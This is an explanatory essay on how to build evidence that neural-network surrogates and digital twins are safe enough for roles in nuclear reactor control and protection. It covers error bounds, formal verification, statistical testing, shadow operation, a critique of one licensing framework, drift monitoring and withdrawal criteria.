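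The easiest way to test a surrogate across its domain is to run the code at randomly chosen conditions and compare its results with the surrogate's. If the error stays within its bound at each of 299 random points, engineers can be 95% confident that it exceeds the bound in no more than 1% of the domain. But an optimising controller may steer the plant into that 1%.

A stronger method uses limits on how fast the two models can change. Between neighbouring runs of the code, for one rod,

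$$\text{error} \le e + \frac{D\,h}{2}$$

where e is the largest error at the runs, h is the spacing between them, and D is the largest possible difference between the surrogate's slope and the code's. Suppose that in both models, withdrawing a rod by one centimetre raises k by between 0 and 0.0004. Their slopes can then differ by at most 0.0004. With runs 1 centimetre apart and errors of up to 0.0001 at the runs, the error at any height is at most 0.0003, or 4% of PUR-1's delayed neutron fraction. This bound covers every rod height, including any that an optimiser would choose.

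The difficulty is the number of runs. One rod that travels 60 centimetres needs 61 runs, which would take about 18 hours at PUR-1's tuned speed of 18 minutes per run. Four such rods need 61⁴ runs, or nearly 14 million, which would take 474 years on the same computers. An owner could reduce this number by allowing only a few rod patterns, which is a good reason to keep the validity domain small. The limit on the code's slope also has to come from physics, since a finite number of runs can't establish it.

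### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can provide the limit on the surrogate's slope by proving a statement for every input in a region instead of testing samples. One useful statement would be that withdrawing a rod never lowers the predicted k. A verification tool takes a network, a statement and a time limit, and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Many tools calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both calculate x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but a tool that tracks only the ranges will calculate an output range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces and checking each separately narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1.

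Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into ten pieces gives 10,000 cases for four rod heights, but 10⁴² for the 42 quantities in the simulated salt-cooled reactor's twin. More advanced tools track how neurons depend on one another and split only where it helps, but a network with few inputs is still much easier to verify over a wide domain.

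*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. The problems include ACAS Xu, aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Tools can prove properties of the small networks over wide ranges of input, but for very large ones they are mostly limited to small changes around a single image. The organisers still call neural-network verification an open problem. A wrong answer, which can result from a bug in the verification software, loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

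A proof shows that the network satisfies a written property, not that it matches the reactor. A network that always predicts a higher k when a control rod comes out can still predict the wrong k. The plant's computer may also round numbers differently from the computer that produced the proof, though at least one of the competing tools, PyRAT, allows for rounding errors.

Some tools can verify a network inside a control loop by calculating, cycle by cycle, every state the plant could reach. Each step slightly overestimates the range. If the overestimate grows by 1% a cycle, after ten minutes of one-second cycles the range will be about 390 times too wide and therefore useless. Closed-loop proofs are therefore most realistic for short periods and simple plant models. One tool, NNV, can switch to conformal prediction for larger networks, but Kaulen and colleagues note that this provides only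 a probabilistic guarantee, and feedback can violate the assumption behind it.

### Closed-loop tests with real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the plant's actual computers, network and controllers to a simulated reactor. The twin's commands change the simulated reactor, whose readings return to the twin through the real equipment. These tests can reveal faults that software tests miss, such as a badly scaled signal or a backup controller that takes over too late. They also measure the longest delays. Even a twin that misses only one deadline in 10,000 would be late about nine times a day on a one-second cycle.

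Engineers can use the same equipment to test the control loop with the largest model errors and delays allowed. If the surrogate's error bound for a rod's effect is 20%, they can make the simulated rod 20% stronger than the surrogate predicts, then 20% weaker, with the longest allowed delay each time. They should also freeze sensor readings, drop messages and disconnect the twin halfway through a power change.

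The main weakness of testing in simulation is the simulated reactor. If it runs the code that the surrogate imitates, it will repeat that code's mistakes, so engineers should use a code that a different team developed. The last step is a trial on the real plant with a deliberately weak actuator, like PUR-1's auxiliary rod. Such trials are rare. According to Theos and colleagues, most proposed nuclear twins remain conceptual, fragmented or limited to non-nuclear tests.

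### How many failure-free tests are enough

Statistical testing estimates how often a component fails. If it fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a chosen limit, testers need enough failure-free tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time on one test rig, at ten minutes a test |
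|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 7 months |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 5.7 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 0.0001 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. If the developers fix the fault, they have new software, and strictly the count starts again.

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) show in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* that testing on this scale is practical. They tested the digital system that runs an experimental loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and can trip the reactor. They used the reactor's risk assessment to choose 10,000 accident conditions, then simulated each one and fed the resulting signals to the real equipment. None of the tests triggered a fault in the software. One apparent failure came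 from the test equipment, and a few early or late trips probably came from inaccurate signal converters. By the formula above, 10,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability below 0.0003.

The team could calculate the accidents in advance because the plant's behaviour before a trip doesn't depend on the trip system. Testers can't do this for a controller because each command changes what happens next, so they would need a live simulation for every test.

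The tests must also be representative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each type of case must be as likely in testing as in operation. Suppose 1% of real demands are of a type missing from the tests, and the component fails on half of them. Its true failure probability is then at least 0.005, which is 50 times the limit that 30,000 successful tests appear to establish. This is a serious problem for learned components because they are most likely to fail in conditions their developers didn't think of.

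Independence between tests is just as important. If testers made 30,000 cases by slightly varying 300 accidents, and the variants of each accident always gave the same result, they would effectively have 300 tests, which would only support a claim that the failure probability is below 0.01. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine this problem for a nuclear protection system and warn that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. Their method includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation.

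Assessors need fewer tests if they have other reasons to trust the software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) combines test results with the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults. If the software passes 3,000 tests, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand can expect a failure probability of at most about 0.000013. For an assessor who was only 10% confident, the limit is about 0.00037, nearly 30 times higher. Both figures pessimistically assume that any faulty version fails at whatever rate makes the final estimate worst. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses similar worst-case reasoning to predict future failure-free operation.

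Careful development can justify high initial confidence that ordinary software has no faults. A neural network would be fault-free only if its error never exceeded the bound anywhere in the domain, and without a proof of that, an assessor has little reason to start near 90% confidence.

### What a year of shadow operation shows

In shadow operation, the twin runs on live plant data while staff record its outputs and leave them unused. If it runs for T years without a failure, and failures would occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is

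$$\lambda < \frac{3}{T}\ \text{per year}$$

One year without a failure at one reactor supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about three a year. Supporting a rate below one every ten years would take 30 failure-free years at one reactor. Thirty identical reactors could provide the same evidence in one failure-free year if each met an equally varied set of conditions.

The evidence is weaker still for a trip function, because a plant may have only one real demand in a year, and a single success is consistent with a failure probability as high as 95%. The twin also completes about 31.5 million one-second cycles in that year, but these are not independent tests, since most repeat nearly the same steady conditions.

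A deeper limitation of testing a controller in shadow operation is that the plant responds only to the existing controller's commands, so nobody sees how it would have responded to the twin's. In the earlier example, a faulty surrogate and one cycle of delay made power swings double about every four cycles. In shadow operation, those swings would not appear because the existing controller would keep power steady, and the twin's recorded commands would differ from the ideal ones only by tiny rod movements.

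A shadow trial is still worth running because it shows what simulations estimate poorly: how often live data go missing, how often the plant leaves the validity domain, how many false alarms the twin raises and how quickly its accuracy declines.

### The Deterministic Assurance Framework

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, try to turn tests of a learned controller into evidence a regulator could use. They claim their framework produces "licensing-grade proof".

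One study compared three controllers on a simulated pressurised-water plant that produces 600 megawatts of electricity. Each adjusts the valve that admits steam to the turbine, and none moves the control rods. One is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The others are a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller, which uses rules based on how large the error is and how fast it is changing. An optimisation algorithm tuned both, so the comparison is a harder test of the neural network than one against a badly tuned PID controller.

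Each controller faced eight fixed scenarios lasting ten minutes. They included gradual and sudden increases in demand, sensor noise, changing plant parameters, a "cascading fault" and a combination of disturbances. To pass, a controller had to clear every one of these gates:

| Gate | Threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time outside safety limits | Zero | Limits on fuel temperature, turbine speed and grid frequency |
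| Load-following index | At least 0.90 | Output within about 2.5 megawatts of demand on average |
| Transient severity score | At most 1.00 | A weighted sum of frequency error, valve movement, valve reversals and overspeed |
| Turbine overspeed | At most 5% | |
| Average composite score | At least 0.90 | Safety, severity, valve effort and load following, over all eight scenarios |
| Randomness of the learned controller's actions | 0.10 to 2.00 nats | Excludes controllers that are too rigid or too erratic |

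The learned controller passed, while the other two controllers failed gates in some of the most severe scenarios. In scenarios where all three stayed within the limits, the learned controller followed demand more closely and moved the valve less. The framework also records every action and estimates which inputs influenced it.

Several parts of this design deserve copying. The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance, gave every controller the same tests and let one failure disqualify a controller. But the plant model is too simple for the conclusion they draw. They set the effects of fuel and coolant temperature on reactivity to zero. In their published equations, the steam valve has no effect on the core, so the reactor makes the same heat whatever the controller does. At 1,000 megawatts of heat, the equations give a steady fuel temperature of

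$$270 + \frac{1{,}000}{20} + \frac{1{,}000}{2} = 820\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

and no valve command could bring it near the 1,500 °C limit. The test therefore covers turbine control and says almost nothing about reactor control.

The frequency results are also hard to interpret. The model treats the grid as an "infinite bus", meaning it is so large that one plant can't change its frequency. Yet the frequency differed between controllers, and the published equations don't explain how. The frequency limit is 49 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, whereas North American grids typically start disconnecting customers automatically before the frequency falls to 59 hertz.

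The scenarios are milder than they sound. The reference change in demand is 24 megawatts, or 4% of output. In the "cascading fault", demand rises and falls but no equipment fails, and the frequency noise never exceeds 0.005 hertz. Some of the gates are also lenient. A valve that reversed direction every twentieth of a second for ten minutes would add only 0.2 to a severity score that can reach 1.00.

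The learned controller had also been trained on the types of disturbance used in the test, apart from the final combination. Its training lasted 15 million steps, equivalent to 1,250 full scenarios. The algorithm that tuned the other controllers used a fixed set of scenarios as well. Good results on familiar scenarios are weak evidence of how a controller would handle new ones.

Ibrahim and Lim base their licensing conclusions on one run of each scenario. They reasonably argue that repeating a deterministic simulation gives the same answer. But a run with a 24-megawatt step doesn't show what would happen with a 40-megawatt step. Even if the eight scenarios had been a random sample of real demands, eight successes would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 31%.

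A separate check repeated the scenarios with three random seeds at two power levels. The learned controller's average composite score was about 0.95 at full power but 0.78 at 80% power, below the framework's threshold of 0.90. The paper's summary still reports that the controller passed every gate at both levels. In the same check, all three controllers had "uniform pass/fail outcomes", so the gates did not distinguish between them.

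The results therefore fall short of the proof needed for licensing. Ibrahim and Lim acknowledge many of the gaps and list temperature feedback, hardware tests, equipment faults, a backup controller and formal verification as future work. Their network has two hidden layers of 512 neurons, which is probably small enough to try verifying with current tools. The framework would already be useful as a quick check on each retrained version of a controller if the scenarios came from a realistic plant model and included some that the developers had never seen.

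### Retraining, drift and withdrawal

Evidence about a neural network applies to one exact set of weights. The IAEA points out that training often starts from random values, so retraining can give a different network even when the data haven't changed.

A frozen model goes out of date, and a continuously updated one is always partly untested. The most practical compromise is to freeze the weights and let a filter adjust a few coefficients within tested limits. For larger changes, engineers can train a new version away from the plant, test it, and run it alongside the old one without giving it control before switching. How much of this process they need to repeat depends on the change.

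| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| A filter adjusts coefficients within tested limits | None, but staff monitor how close the coefficients are to the limits |
| Retraining on new data, with the same inputs and domain | Surrogate errors in every region, formal proofs, closed-loop tests and a short shadow trial |
| New fuel or a new core arrangement | All of the above, plus a comparison of the parent code with measurements from the new core |
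| New sensors, network or controller | Hardware tests, delay measurements and stability analysis |
| A wider domain or more control over the plant | The whole assurance case, because the top claim has changed |

A retrained model can be better on average but worse in one important region, so an owner should compare the versions region by region. Frequent retraining is impractical for a function that needs 30,000 tests, because at ten minutes a test, seven rigs would have to run continuously for a month to test each new version.

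Staff also need to know when the current version of the twin has become unreliable. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the plant's data no longer resemble the training data, from model drift, in which the model no longer describes the plant. They recommend considering automated monitoring for both. Detecting model drift requires an independent comparison, such as a daily check of the twin's power estimate against the power calculated from the coolant's heat.

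Small errors are easier to detect if software adds them up. Let z<sub>t</sub> be the day's difference divided by its normal standard deviation, and let

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The software raises an alarm when S<sub>t</sub> exceeds 5, and a matching sum detects errors in the other direction. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, this method detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation in about 10 days on average. An alarm triggered only when one day's difference exceeds three standard deviations takes about 44 days to detect the same shift. The summing method also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 465 days rather than every 370.

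The owner should write the withdrawal criteria before the twin enters service, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running. Reasonable criteria would be that:

- the plant leaves the validity domain, or the twin loses the readings it needs to check this;
- the twin misses more deadlines in a row than the stability analysis allowed;
- a drift alarm continues after staff have checked the instruments;
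- the backup controller takes over more often than the assurance case assumed;
- someone changes the core, a sensor or the software without an assessment.

The first two need an automatic response. Suppose the case is based on the backup controller taking over five times a year. Three or more takeovers in one month would then happen by chance in fewer than 1% of months, so three would be a sensible limit.

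After a withdrawal, staff should find the cause and update the assurance case before they reconnect the twin. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar approach in other industries, called continuous recertification, in which monitoring triggers the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. Each review needs a fixed pass mark, or it may become routine approval of whatever is already running.

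### Could a learned component perform a protection function?

Protection is in some ways an easier task for a neural network than control. The network only has to decide whether to trip, and its designers can make it trip when in doubt. It can have few inputs and fixed weights, which makes formal verification more realistic. Testers can also replay precalculated accidents. A learned estimate of fuel temperature might detect a local hot spot that a trip on total power would miss. The core protection calculators already use a live model successfully in a protection system.

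The argument against using learned components for reactor protection is that they have the weakest evidence for a function that needs the strongest. Serious accidents are so rare that nearly all the training and test data must come from simulation. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say the consequences of an AI failure may be so severe in some uses that those uses would be very hard to justify. A simpler physics model may do the same job with equations that reviewers can follow.

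Tripping when in doubt can also cause false trips. A network that makes a decision every second makes about 31.5 million a year. To cause no more than one false trip every ten years, it could be wrong on only about three decisions in a billion, if errors were independent. Four channels running identical networks would not help much, since they would share the same faults.

A learned trip could be added to the existing trips without replacing any of them. If it used separate equipment and could not block the others, the plant would be no worse protected than before if the learned trip failed to act. That would no longer be true if the owner later used the learned trip to justify relaxing the older limits. False trips from the new system would still put extra strain on the plant.

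The case against relying on a learned component for protection is stronger at present. Nobody has published an error bound for a nuclear surrogate that covers its whole domain and includes its parent code's error. Without one, 30,000 successful simulated tests could all share the same mistake. This could change for a small, frozen network with a narrow task. The regulators also leave the possibility open, noting that better verification methods may develop.

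### Evidence for each role

The table below synthesizes the evidence discussed here and is not an official scheme. Each role also needs the evidence listed for the roles above it.

| Role of the twin | Additional evidence before use | What to monitor during use |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Parent code checked against plant measurements; surrogate errors reported by region; blind tests that count missed events and false alarms; a shadow trial | Drift against an independent instrument |
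| Advice | Simulator trials in which licensed operators receive some wrong advice; forecast errors for the actions the twin recommends | Wrong recommendations, and how many of them operators caught |
| Setting targets | Stability analysis with the largest error and delay; hardware tests with injected faults; a separate device that rejects targets outside a fixed range | Rejected targets and missed deadlines |
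| Moving an actuator | A bound on the error in each command's effect; tests of the backup controller's takeover; a plant trial with a weak actuator; analysis showing that protection can handle the worst command | Takeovers by the backup controller, demands on the protection system, and wear |
| Protection | Frozen weights; an error bound that includes the parent code; formal proofs of key properties; about 30,000 independent, representative tests for a failure probability below 0.0001; a different kind of trip as backup | Every real demand and false trip, with a full repeat of the evidence after any change to the weights |
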